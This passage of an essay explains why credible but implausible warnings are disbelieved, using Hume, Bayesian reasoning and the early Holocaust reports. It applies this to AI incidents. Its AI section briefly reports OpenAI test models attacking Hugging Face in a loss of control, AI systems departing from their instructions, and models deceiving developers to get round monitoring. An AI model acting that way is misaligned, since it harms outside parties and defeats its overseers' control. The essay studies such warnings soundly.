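# Why accurate warnings are disbelieved when they sound implausible, and what follows for AI incidents

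## What is a credible but implausible warning?

A credible but implausible warning comes from a reliable source and describes something that sounds very unlikely. Examples include the first reports of the Holocaust, Ignaz Semmelweis's finding in the 1840s that doctors carried childbed fever to their patients on their hands, and the tips about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud that reached US financial regulators years before it collapsed. These warnings were accurate, but many people who could have acted on them rejected them. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because developers have begun to report behaviour in their own systems that sounds like fiction.

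A warning can be credible but implausible whether or not it is accurate. A reliable source can be wrong, and the person who hears the warning does not yet know whether the source is wrong this time.

### Judging the source and judging the claim

Anyone who receives a warning judges the source's credibility and the claim's plausibility. Credibility is how much one can trust the source to know the truth and tell it. Plausibility is how likely the claim seems before one considers who is making it. NATO's intelligence services grade the two separately, with a letter from A to F for the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the content, so a bizarre report from a thoroughly trusted informant might be graded A5.

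*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments based on this division. Volunteers read short claims on several topics, with each claim attributed to a more or less reliable person. One topic, the best remedy for a severe cough, provides examples of all four combinations.

| | Claim seems likely | Claim seems unlikely |
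|---|---|---|
| **Reliable source** | A clinical nurse specialist recommends lots to drink | A clinical nurse specialist recommends valium, a sedative |
| **Unreliable source** | A drug addict recommends lots to drink | A drug addict recommends valium |

The nurse who recommends valium is the difficult case, because the listener has to give up either some trust in the nurse or some confidence about what valium is for. When the addict recommends drinking plenty, a doubtful source is also making a plausible claim, but the listener doesn't have to revise either belief to accept the advice, having already agreed with it.

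People can judge a source's reliability separately from the likelihood of its claim. The US Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter did this when he said of the Polish courier Jan Karski that he was not calling him a liar but could not believe him. Facing History & Ourselves' *The Difference between Knowing and Believing* reprints his words. Participants in experiments, however, mostly let one judgement affect the other. In one experiment, 131 people rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning what the source had claimed. The rating fell by about 1.1 points on average after an unlikely claim and rose by about half a point after a likely one. In a companion experiment, 99 people rated the claim instead. Their belief rose by 1.8 points when they learned that the source was reliable and fell by 0.7 when they learned that it was unreliable. When Collins and colleagues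 repeated the companion experiment with paid online workers, the shifts were larger, 2.2 points up and 1.7 down.

It can be reasonable to trust a source less after it makes an unlikely claim. The experiments tested two formal models of how a careful reasoner should treat testimony, and under both, a person who announces that the Earth is flat becomes less trustworthy on other matters. But this means that someone who reports something strange and true also loses some of the credibility the report depends on. The experiments also found that belief dropped after an unreliable source had spoken. If this carries over to warnings, a warning from someone the audience distrusts could leave that audience less worried than silence would have. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the participants had nothing at stake and knew only one line about each source. A source with a long record would presumably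 lose less credibility.

When people don't know a source's track record, they rely more on how plausible the claim sounds. *Knowledge through social networks* describes two strategies left to people who have no personal contact with a source, such as climate scientists. They can assume that the source is moderately reliable, or they can judge it by how well its claims match what they expect. Most of the public has no personal contact with AI researchers either.

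### Where a warning can fail

Disbelief is only one reason warnings fail. Researchers who study floods, hurricanes and chemical leaks have found that people almost never go straight from hearing an alert to protecting themselves. According to the US National Academies' review of this research, *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), people first work out what the message means, whether to believe it, whether it concerns them and what to do, and they check with others as they do so. Researchers call this checking "milling", and it happens whatever the hazard and whoever sends the warning.

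A warning can therefore fail at five stages. A smoke alarm in a block of flats illustrates each of them:

1. The warning does not arrive. The battery is dead.
2. It arrives and the recipient does not understand it. A guest takes the noise for a car alarm in the street.
3. The recipient understands it and does not believe it. A resident knows the sound and puts it down to burnt toast.
4. The recipient believes it only in the abstract. The resident accepts that there is a fire somewhere in the building, and does not connect this with the flat they are sitting in.
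5. The recipient believes it and does not act. The resident knows the fire is close and goes to look for the cat.

A remedy that works at one stage may do nothing at another. If the battery is dead, the warning needs a better channel. The confused guest needs plainer wording. According to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, incomplete, ambiguous or overly technical messages delay decisions. The resident who suspects that toast set off the alarm needs confirmation, ideally from another source. The National Academies report that people are more likely to conclude they must act when they can see or smell signs of the hazard themselves.

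When people believe a warning only in the abstract, details of place and time help by telling them whether they are among those at risk. Confirmation also helps. FEMA's *Experiential Factors*, training material from the US federal emergency agency, makes this point about people who think that disasters happen to others.

The resident with the cat doesn't need more evidence. In studies of evacuations, households with children or pets tended to delay leaving until everyone was together, and people responded better when a message told them exactly what to do. A pet carrier by the door would save more time than a louder alarm. The institutional equivalent would be an official who is fully persuaded but has no authority or budget to act.

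Popular accounts tend to call all of this "disbelief". The Facing History & Ourselves text is about why leaders "responded with disbelief" to reports of Nazi mass killing, and some of them did. But it also quotes the Dutch theologian W. A. Visser 't Hooft on people who lived "in a twilight between knowing and not knowing" because they felt unable to face what the facts implied. His description is much closer to the fourth stage than to the third. Another witness may persuade someone who doubts the facts, but will probably not help someone who accepts them but has not taken them in.

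### Evidence and the threshold for action

The smoke alarm illustrates most of the terms needed for the third stage, belief. Suppose the alarm goes off at seven in the evening. Before it sounded, the chance that the flat was on fire at that minute was tiny. This is the prior probability, the probability a person gives to a claim before the new report arrives. It is similar to plausibility, but plausibility is an impression, and something may seem absurd only because nobody in the room has seen it happen. A prior probability can rest on better grounds, such as a record of how often kitchens catch fire.

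The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A fire alarm that sounds in nearly every fire and almost never otherwise has a high ratio. If it also sounds whenever somebody makes toast, the ratio is low, and the alarm is weak evidence of a fire. A credible source is much more likely to report something when it is true than when it is false, so its reports have a high likelihood ratio.

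Several reports are stronger evidence than one if they are independent, meaning that they do not share a source or a cause of error, so one could be wrong without the others being wrong. Smelling smoke adds to the evidence from a fire alarm because the smell does not depend on the alarm's wiring. Nine more alarms on the same circuit add very little, because they all sound when any one of them does. A neighbour who hammers on doors in the rain at three in the morning also makes a warning more convincing, because someone who did not believe it would be unlikely to go to that trouble. Such an act is called a costly signal.

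But the resident can find out by walking to the kitchen. This is a decisive check, a test (usually an easy one) whose result would settle whether the warning is true. The walk takes half a minute and a fire can kill, so it is worth checking even if the resident is fairly sure the cause is toast. The action threshold is the probability at which investigating or taking precautions is worth the effort or disruption. It is often far below the probability at which a person would believe the warning, so ignoring a warning can be a mistake even when disbelieving it is reasonable. The threshold also depends on the action, and is very low for looking in the kitchen but higher for waking the whole building.

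Governments face the same choice with more at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This dilemma applies to laws that are hard to undo, but much less to an inquiry that takes little effort.

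A false alarm is a warning of a danger that did not exist, such as a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast. If the resident took a pan off the stove just in time to prevent a fire, the danger was real but averted. Either case can end with no fire and no damage, which makes it hard to judge afterwards how accurate past warnings were.

### Why warnings about AI are often of this kind

Many recent warnings about AI concern agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions, such as running programs, without a person approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and common, in an industry that generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices.

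*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), limits the term "AI incident" to events in which an AI system actually harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses separately, as "AI hazards". This definition is sensible for counting injuries, but it leaves out many events that might serve as warnings. California's bill SB 53 of 2025 covers more. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, "critical safety incidents" include a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The wider sense is more useful here, so this report defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it, or acts against its operators' intentions in a way that could cause harm.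 A warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that could persuade people that a larger danger is real.

Reports of such events start with a low prior probability, partly because the events have few precedents. Models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers saw the attack as the first real-world case of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about. AI harms in general are not rare. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,001 incidents since 2016 from public databases, counting only events that involved harm. But a system breaking out of a test and attacking an outside organization had almost no precedent. Precedents are now becoming less scarce. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026)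 coded 18 incidents of AI systems departing from their rules or instructions, some of them in simulations, from disclosures up to the end of September 2026. Judgments of plausibility formed in spring 2026 are therefore out of date.

The events also resemble fiction. The programmer Simon Willison titled a post on the July attack *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). This resemblance is not evidence against a report, but it makes the report easy for listeners to classify as fiction.

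Incidents also differ in who reports them. The public databases rely on press coverage, and companies seldom disclose much elsewhere. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Incidents inside AI laboratories are different because journalists cannot see them happen. Of the 16 entries in Lemieux and Abouzeid's table of sources, nine rely on a developer's account alone, and only four have no developer among their sources. Their method favors developers' accounts because it excludes incidents known only from the press, but it is hard to see who else could have supplied most of these accounts.

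Outside scrutiny of the July attack also depended heavily on the companies. Three days after OpenAI acknowledged its role, Fortune (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face later published its own technical account. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) explained that OpenAI provided the full story of events on its side, while the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined one week of it, at OpenAI's request and using transcripts OpenAI supplied.

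A credible source both knows the truth and tells it, but the source of one of these warnings may meet only the first condition. A developer usually knows the most about what its system did, but it may gain or lose money and reputation depending on how people react. A listener may therefore doubt the claim because it is strange and doubt the developer because it has a stake in the reaction, with little independent evidence to settle either doubt.

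The first question is when disbelief is a mistake. The outcome alone cannot settle this, because someone who rejects a hundred absurd reports and is wrong about one may have reasoned well every time. The second question is what evidence overcomes mistaken disbelief soon enough for the warning to be useful.

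## When is it reasonable to disbelieve a reliable witness?

The best-known defence of disbelieving a trustworthy person comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume was writing about religious miracles, but his argument applies to any report that conflicts with the listener's experience. He argued that people trust witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Experience also teaches them which events are rare. When a good witness reports a very rare event, the listener has to weigh the chance that it happened against the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken.

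Hume's maxim was that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. His essay cites a Roman saying about stories too incredible to accept even from Cato, a statesman famous for his integrity. Frankfurter's answer to Karski had much the same form.

### Hume's maxim and Price's lottery

The maxim works well for medical tests. Peter Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, imagines a patient, Fred, who tests positive for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is right 99.9% of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. Fred's chance of having it is only 1 in 1,002, because the condition is a thousand times rarer than the test's errors. Most people would conclude that he almost certainly has it, because they ignore how rare the condition is. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate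 fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with anticipating them by more than two centuries.

Richard Price, a minister and an early writer on actuarial science, replied in 1767 that Hume's maxim would make people reject reports they rightly accept every day. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine unusual stories, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each event is rarer than an error in the newspaper, so a reader who followed Hume would reject all nine stories, although six are true. Similarly, people believe the announcement of a winning lottery number, even though any particular number had only a tiny chance of winning. Price concluded that if an honest witness is right nine times in ten, whatever that witness reports is 90% likely to be true, however improbable it was beforehand. The philosopher of science John Earman reprints Price's reply in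 *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) and reworks the dispute using modern probability theory.

Earman shows that Price is right about lotteries and Hume is right about some other cases. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and a witness who is right nine times in ten announces that ticket 79 has won. If the witness's mistakes are spread evenly over the other tickets, the chance that 79 won is 90%, and it would be the same with a million tickets. Now suppose an urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who mistakes the colour one time in ten reports that it is white. The chance that it is white is only 1 in 112.

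The witnesses are equally accurate, and a white ball is as rare as a win for ticket 79, but the two cases differ in how often a mistake produces the report. A witness who misreads a lottery ticket could report any of 999 wrong numbers, so a false report of "79" happens only about once in 10,000 draws. With the urn, every mistake about a black ball produces a false report of "white", which happens about once in ten draws.

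A motive to lie can make a witness's report of a lottery result much less credible. The French mathematician Laplace considered a witness who has an interest in ticket 79. If this witness names 79 every time the report is false, the chance that a report of 79 is true drops from 90% to 1 in 112. Price had similarly noticed that people would believe at once that number 1,500 was drawn first in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally likely, because number 1 makes a better story. For the same reason, a warning that serves the speaker's interest is weaker evidence than the same warning from someone with nothing to gain.

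So Hume's argument holds when an event's rarity doesn't make false reports of it much rarer. In Millican's example, someone looking over a foggy Scottish loch at twilight may mistake a floating log for a monster whether or not monsters exist. Price's argument holds when a false report could take many forms and nobody has a reason to prefer the one given. Most strange warnings seem closer to the urn case, because there are usually only a few common ways to be wrong about them. Specific details can move a warning towards the lottery case, but only if a mistaken or lying witness would have been unlikely to come up with them.

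Earman and Millican disagree about how much credit Hume deserves. Earman reads Hume's maxim as the tautology that testimony makes a miracle believable only if it makes the miracle more likely than not. Millican reads it as a comparison between the usual error rate of that kind of testimony and the rarity of the event. Millican's reading seems closer to Hume's text, and it gives the listener something to calculate. But he accepts that the comparison fails in cases like Price's lottery.

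### Bayes' rule and the second witness

Bayes' rule covers both the lottery and the urn. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio**

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000, or odds of 1 to 99,999. A witness reports the event in 90% of cases where it happens and 0.1% of cases where it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 0.1, or 900. The witness's report therefore raises the odds to 900 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.9%.

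In 10 million similar situations, the event happens 100 times, and the witness correctly reports 90 of these. The witness also reports the event in 0.1% of the cases where it did not happen, which adds about 10,000 false reports. Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 reports are true. The witness is excellent by most standards, but a listener is right to think that any one report is probably wrong.

A second witness of the same quality raises the probability that the event happened to about 89%, provided that the two are independent. Both witnesses report the event in 81 of the 100 cases where it happens. Both report it falsely in only about 10 of the others, because two errors that each occur once in a thousand cases coincide once in a million. The event therefore happened in 81 of the 91 cases where both report it. A third such witness would raise the probability to over 99.9%.

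If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, there are still 90 true reports and 10,000 false ones, and the probability is still 0.9%. A partly independent witness also helps much less than one might expect. Suppose the second witness has a one-in-ten chance of making the same mistake whenever the first is wrong. Then there are 81 true joint reports and about 1,000 false ones, so the probability is only 7.5%.

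The mathematician Charles Babbage argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could overcome any improbability, as long as it was finite. Earman's version of the proof works even if each witness is more likely than not to report the event when it hasn't happened, provided they are more likely still to report it when it has. But independence is hard to achieve. Earman discusses people who say that aliens abducted them. Many draw similar pictures of their captors, which he attributes to the films and television programmes they have all seen. Keeping witnesses apart might not make their reports independent, because human brains could be prone to the same kind of false experience.

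An odd claim can be more believable because of its oddness when independent witnesses agree on it. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann discuss this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in *Testimony* (2003). Suppose two strangers each describe a man running from a bank. They could both mention a dark coat just by guessing, but it is very unlikely that both would guess he had a parrot on his shoulder.

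This arithmetic supports the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which Earman considers a platitude that everyone in the eighteenth-century debate already accepted. He quotes a version of it from Peter Annet, one of Hume's contemporaries. A claim with a prior of 1 in 100,000 becomes more likely than not only if the combined likelihood ratio exceeds 99,999. But evidence that strong can look ordinary. The two unremarkable witnesses above have a combined ratio of 810,000, and an ordinary announcement of the winning number in a million-ticket lottery has a ratio of about 9 million. The slogan is misleading if it leads people to demand a spectacular kind of proof when a second, unconnected report would be enough.

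### Why a strange claim lowers trust in the witness

The discussion so far has assumed that the listener knows exactly how reliable the witness is. Usually the listener also has to estimate this, and the estimate tends to fall after an unlikely claim, as it did in the experiments by Collins and colleagues. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two models in which the listener revises belief in the claim and trust in the source together.

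In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and the listener does not know which. Suppose the listener is 90% sure that the source is reliable, gives the claim a 1% probability, and thinks an unreliable source would assert it half the time. When the source asserts the claim, the listener's belief in it rises from 1% to about 16%, while trust in the source falls from 90% to about 15%. If a second source of the same standing independently confirms the claim, trust in the first recovers to 74%. If a third source does too, it reaches 93%, higher than where it started. Jens Koed Madsen, who compared people's judgements with this model, calls the predicted change in trust U-shaped.

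In this model, trust in a source falls only if unreliable sources make the claim more often than it is true, and the more often they make it, the further trust falls. If they would make the 1% claim only one time in a hundred, trust stays at 90%. So a listener has good reason to trust someone less for repeating a story that unreliable sources often tell, but much less reason if the claim is strange and unreliable sources never make it.

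The philosopher Erik Olsson's model also allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. Merdes and colleagues ran simulations in which listeners began with an average trust of two-thirds. Under Olsson's formula, one claim that the listener considers 1% likely lowers this trust to about 50%, and a second, unrelated claim that seems equally unlikely lowers it to about 40%. From then on, the listener takes whatever the source says as evidence for the opposite. This could be a serious problem for anyone whose work involves repeatedly reporting improbable dangers.

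It is less clear that people should revise their trust in this way. In the simulations, each listener received ten reports from one source. Listeners who revised their trust ended up with about as accurate beliefs as those who kept it fixed at 66%. When listeners held correct but extreme prior beliefs, those who revised their trust almost ignored the reports. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can estimate reliability well without some record of how the source's past reports turned out. If such a record exists, it is probably a better guide to reliability than how strange the latest claim sounds.

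Listeners can also make the mistake of counting an event's improbability twice. The 0.9% figure in the worked example already takes full account of it, so a listener who then decides that the witness must be unreliable should not discount the report again. Earman finds a similar error in the second half of Hume's maxim, where Hume subtracts the weaker evidence from the stronger even when the testimony outweighs the evidence against the event.

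### When to check a claim one does not believe

Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons without seeing one decay, yet they still spend money on experiments to detect proton decay. Earman uses this example against the view that uniform experience makes an exception impossible, since nobody would pay to look for something with a probability of zero. He attributes that view to Hume, though Millican denies that Hume held it. The example also shows that people can sensibly pay to investigate something they do not expect to find.

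The point at which a check becomes worthwhile follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *L* the loss that people could avoid if they discovered this in time, and *C* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected avoidable loss is *p* × *L*. With a decisive check they pay *C* and avoid the loss. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

***p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L***

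A check is worthwhile when *p* exceeds the action threshold, *C* / *L*. In the worked example *p* is about 0.9%, so the avoidable loss must be more than about 112 times the cost of the check. A $1,000 check is worth making if it could save more than about $112,000. An office that investigated every report of this quality would find that about one in 112 was true, but with avoidable losses that large it would still save more than it spent on average.

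Before the witness spoke, checking the claim would have been worthwhile only if the avoidable loss was at least 100,000 times the cost of the check. After the witness's report, the claim was still more than 99% likely to be false, but a check was almost 900 times as valuable as before.

The calculation assumes that the check always gives the right answer. If it would miss half of all true warnings, the avoidable loss has to be about 224 times the loss from checking. The loss from checking should include staff time and any harm the investigation does, such as damage to an innocent person's reputation. The value of *p* depends partly on how often similar warnings turn out to be false.

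Hume objected to checking implausible stories. In a 1761 letter that Earman quotes, he asked whether a man of sense should run after "every silly tale of witches or hobgoblins or fairies", and added that everyone who examined such nonsense ended up believing it. In his essay on miracles, he also praises the French Cardinal de Retz for rejecting a story about a leg that grew back without first tracing how the falsehood arose.

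This objection has some force when investigators can only question more witnesses. That can take months and may settle nothing, and the witnesses may be sincere but all wrong for the same reason. The objection is much weaker when a decisive check does not depend on the witnesses. For example, regulators could have asked a third party whether Bernard Madoff's reported trades had taken place, and a check like that is unlikely to lead anyone into a false belief, such as a belief in witches.

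A harder problem is that the formula seems to reward exaggeration. If someone threatens a large enough disaster, *p* × *L* will exceed the cost of a check even when *p* is tiny. People who invent threats have a reason to invent big ones, so a claim of enormous loss often deserves a lower *p*. An institution with limited staff can also rank warnings by expected loss avoided per dollar of checking, which tends to favour quick and decisive tests. Neither answer fully solves the problem for claims about catastrophe. But many real warnings do not raise it, because the check takes an afternoon and the possible loss is large but not extreme. It is unreasonable to refuse to check such a warning, even when it is reasonable to disbelieve it.

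### When there is no precedent

All these calculations need a prior probability, and for some events there is no good way to get one. Hume's example was an Indian prince who had never experienced cold weather and refused to believe that water could turn solid. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly" and that it would take very strong testimony to persuade him. Price discussed John Locke's similar story about a king of Siam and blamed the king's disbelief on ignorance.

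A long run of uniform experience gives some guidance. Under a rule associated with Laplace, if something has happened in all of *n* trials and the listener knows nothing else about it, the chance of an exception on the next trial is 1 in *n* + 2. Price applied the same reasoning to a die that had landed on one face a million times in a row. The next throw would almost certainly show that face again, but there was no reason to think every later throw would, and an exception was more likely than not within the next 1.6 million throws.

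The prince's experience did not include the relevant trials. He had seen water stay liquid thousands of times, but always in warm weather. He had no observations of water in a Russian winter, and with *n* equal to zero the rule gives a probability of one half, which mostly reflects his ignorance. Hume conceded in a later note that nobody in a hot country could have learned from experience what water does in a cold one. Similarly, decades in which ordinary software never attacked another company are weak evidence about what an AI agent will do.

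Without direct precedents, a listener can look for analogies. Earman points out that the prince would have seen molten metal harden as it cooled, which should have made solid water seem at least possible. For visits by aliens, he derives a low but nonzero prior from the number of stars with planets and the share of those planets that might support life. These methods can rule out extreme confidence, but they rarely give a precise figure. As Earman admits, someone who wants an analogy can almost always find one. Two careful people may end up with priors that differ by a factor of thousands, and they can't tell from the rules of probability alone which of them is right.

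They may still agree on what to do. The table applies the witnesses from the worked example to three different priors.

| Prior probability | After one witness | After two independent witnesses | Avoidable loss that justifies a check after one witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 99.9% | about 2 times the cost |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 89% | about 112 times the cost |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.009% | 7.5% | about 11,100 times the cost |

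After hearing one witness, a person who started at 1 in 1,000 thinks the claim is about as likely as not, while a person who started at 1 in 10 million still thinks it is almost certainly false. But if a check costs $1,000 and could prevent a loss of $20 million, both should want it done. Their different priors affect the decision only when the avoidable loss is between about 2 and 11,100 times the cost of the check. When a check is cheap and the danger is serious, they can run the check without first agreeing on how implausible the claim is.

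## Why were the first reports of the Holocaust not believed?

Allied governments had evidence of mass killing almost from the start of the Holocaust. German police and SS units began shooting Jews in large numbers after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and British codebreakers were soon reading some of the units' radio reports. On 12 September, British intelligence told Prime Minister Winston Churchill that the German police were killing every Jew they caught, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Riegner Telegram*. Reports of a plan to kill all the Jews of Europe, a much stranger claim, arrived from May 1942 onwards. Officials, members of the public and many Jews did not believe them.

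### The Bund report

The earliest of these reports came from the Bund, a Jewish socialist party with an underground organization in the Warsaw ghetto. Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews in Nazi-Occupied Countries* names the sender as Leon Feiner. His report listed the killings by town and month. It described the camp at Chelmno, where the Germans killed people in vans with exhaust gas, and estimated that 700,000 Polish Jews were already dead. The true figure was much higher. Feiner warned that no Jews in Europe would survive the war unless the Allies acted.

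In Yad Vashem's *The Allies and the Holocaust Part I*, the historian David Silberklang says that Polish socialists gave the report to Swedish businessmen, who took it to the Polish embassy in Stockholm. It reached the Polish government-in-exile in London on 31 May 1942. The government was shocked by the report and wanted to publicize it. The BBC let the government broadcast the news, but only on the service for listeners abroad.

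The Polish and British governments held a joint press conference on 9 July. Poland sent its deputy prime minister, and Britain sent Brendan Bracken, the minister of information, who also ran wartime propaganda. Silberklang takes the choice of Bracken as a sign that the British government half believed the report. That may be right, but an information minister is also an obvious choice for a press conference, and The Algemeiner's *How America First Learned of the Holocaust* (2012) notes that *The Times* and other British newspapers covered the report prominently. Silberklang's other example is more persuasive: an American Jewish magazine published an issue with one article on the systematic annihilation of the Jews and another on how life was going on inside the ghettos.

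### The Riegner telegram

The next warning came from Eduard Schulte, a German who managed a mining firm. The SS chief Heinrich Himmler dined at the firm's villa near Auschwitz after touring the camp in July 1942. Schulte learned of the extermination plan and took the news to Switzerland, where it reached Gerhart Riegner, the Geneva representative of the World Jewish Congress, through two intermediaries.

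On 8 August Riegner asked the American consulate to inform the Allied governments and Rabbi Stephen Wise, the organization's president in New York. He reported that Hitler's headquarters was considering a plan to deport between 3.5 and 4 million Jews to the east and kill them all that autumn, possibly with prussic acid. He added that he could not confirm it.

The vice-consul, Howard Elting, judged Riegner's credibility separately from the plausibility of his report. In his memorandum, reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Riegner Report*, Elting wrote that he told Riegner the report seemed "fantastic". Riegner answered that he had thought so too, but that the mass deportations confirmed by his contacts in several countries made such a plan conceivable. Elting described Riegner as "a serious and balanced individual", noted that Riegner's informant had supplied reliable information twice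 before, and recommended sending the report on.

Leland Harrison, the senior American diplomat in Switzerland, forwarded the report and wrote in a note that it had the "earmarks of war rumor inspired by fear". He thought the deportees were dying of mistreatment, hunger and disease, and that frightened people had turned these deaths into a story about a plan to kill them.

Harrison's doubt was defensible when he wrote it. The report had passed through several people, he had nothing to confirm it, and he could explain how a false version might have arisen. The report was also partly wrong, because it said the killing was planned for autumn when the Germans had already killed well over a million Jews.

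The State Department's response is much harder to defend. Riegner had asked the Allies to try every means of confirming or disproving the report. Officials in Washington instead discussed whether to let Wise see it. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Undelivered Telegram from Gerhart Riegner to Rabbi Stephen Wise* quotes Paul Culbertson, an official in the European division, who disliked the idea of showing it to Wise but worried that he "might put up a kick" if he found out later. Culbertson drafted a letter to Wise, and his supervisor wrote "Do not send" on it. The department told its diplomats in Switzerland that the information was apparently unsubstantiated, but it had not tried to substantiate it.

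Wise got the message anyway. Riegner had also gone to the British consulate. After some debate about "embarrassing repercussions", the Foreign Office passed his message to Sydney Silverman, a member of Parliament who represented the World Jewish Congress in Britain. Silverman's copy reached Wise on 29 August. Wise took it to Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, who asked him to say nothing in public while the department investigated.

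From September to November, Welles made the check that Riegner had requested, gathering evidence from American diplomats in Switzerland, the Red Cross and the Vatican. Wise later recalled, in a passage that Jewish Virtual Library reprints, that four sworn statements arrived from Bern and that Welles told him they confirmed his "deepest fears". The investigation reached the right conclusion in less than three months, but by Silberklang's estimate, the Germans were killing more than 10,000 Jews a day in central Poland alone in late summer 1942.

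Jewish leaders also doubted what they heard. In late August Richard Lichtheim, a Zionist representative in Geneva, sent colleagues in Jerusalem a report on the killings from a non-Jewish source in Poland. They replied, in a letter included in Jewish Virtual Library's collection, that one should distinguish reality from "imagination aggravated by justified fear". Their explanation was very close to Harrison's, even though they had every reason to care about the victims.

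Lichtheim answered that a second, independent source in a key position had confirmed the facts. Reports of deportations from western Europe and Hitler's public statements also fitted this account. In October, Lichtheim concluded that most of the Jews in occupied Europe were already dead. He had no eyewitness, and reached this conclusion by asking whether so many unconnected reports could all be wrong.

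### The Allied declaration

On 24 November 1942, Wise told the press what he knew. American newspapers reported the next day that Germany had killed two million Jews and planned to kill the rest, but most put the story on an inside page. Some of the details Wise had collected, including a claim that the Germans processed corpses into soap and fertilizer, were false.

On 17 December eleven governments and the French National Committee declared that Germany was carrying out Hitler's intention "to exterminate the Jewish people in Europe". Hansard's *United Nations Declaration*, the parliamentary record, describes members of the House of Commons standing in silence after the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, read the declaration out. This time the news made the front pages. Wise had already announced most of what the declaration contained, and its estimate of "many hundreds of thousands" of victims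 was far lower than his. But Silberklang thinks many people accepted it because it came from governments.

A member asked Eden what relief was immediately practicable. He replied that whatever the Allies could do at this stage "must inevitably be slight".

### Karski and Frankfurter

Jan Karski had reached Britain in November, a month before the declaration. Before he left Poland, two Jewish leaders had asked him to carry a message to the Allies and urged him to see the conditions for himself, because an eyewitness would be more convincing. He went into the Warsaw ghetto twice. He also entered a camp in a guard's uniform and watched guards force Jews into freight cars. Karski believed the camp was Belzec. His biographer E. Thomas Wood later established that it was Izbica, a transit camp, but the mistaken name does not change what Karski saw there.

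Silberklang believes that Karski had a real influence on the declaration, partly because British and American officials regarded a Polish envoy as one of their own. They might have dismissed a traumatized refugee or a Soviet official. Other reports that reached them at the same time gave much the same account.

In the summer of 1943 Karski travelled to Washington, where he met Justice Frankfurter, who was Jewish and close to President Roosevelt. Karski described the meeting in the *Jan Karski audio interview*, recorded with Wood. Frankfurter said he had heard conflicting reports and asked what was happening to the Jews. Karski spent about 20 minutes telling him what he had seen. Frankfurter paced, sat down again and said he was unable to believe it. The Polish ambassador, a friend of Frankfurter's, protested that Frankfurter could not call Karski a liar to his face. Frankfurter replied that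 he had not called him a liar.

This story comes from Karski, who told it decades later to the film-maker Claude Lanzmann in 1978, the historian Walter Laqueur in 1979 and an audience at Stanford in 1995. The details vary. In the account that Laqueur published, which Power Line's *Long Day's Journey into Shoah* (2024) quotes, Frankfurter says "I don't believe you", which is blunter than saying he is unable to. In the Stanford University News Service's report (1995), Frankfurter paces the room after the ambassador's protest instead of before it. The distinction between lying and not being believed appears in every account, but the accounts are not independent evidence because they all come from Karski.

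Karski admits gaps in his memory, which is some reason to trust what he does claim to remember. In the Polish History Museum's *Claude Lanzmann Shoah Collection, Interview with Jan Karski (part 10)*, he says he cannot remember how various bishops, or Rabbi Wise, reacted to his account, and he refuses to guess. His report of Frankfurter's answer is probably accurate in gist, though not reliable word for word.

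Frankfurter thought Karski was honest but found his story implausible. An honest man's report can be false only if he is mistaken, and according to Karski, Frankfurter never suggested how someone could be mistaken about what he had watched from close by. The claim was also no longer an unsupported rumour, because Frankfurter's own government had endorsed it seven months earlier.

So Frankfurter was probably describing a limit of his own mind, not estimating how likely the report was to be true. The theologian Visser 't Hooft overcame a similar difficulty. He had dismissed the reports as propaganda until he heard an eyewitness, and Facing History & Ourselves quotes him as saying that he then had no excuse for shutting his mind to them.

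### The Vrba-Wetzler report

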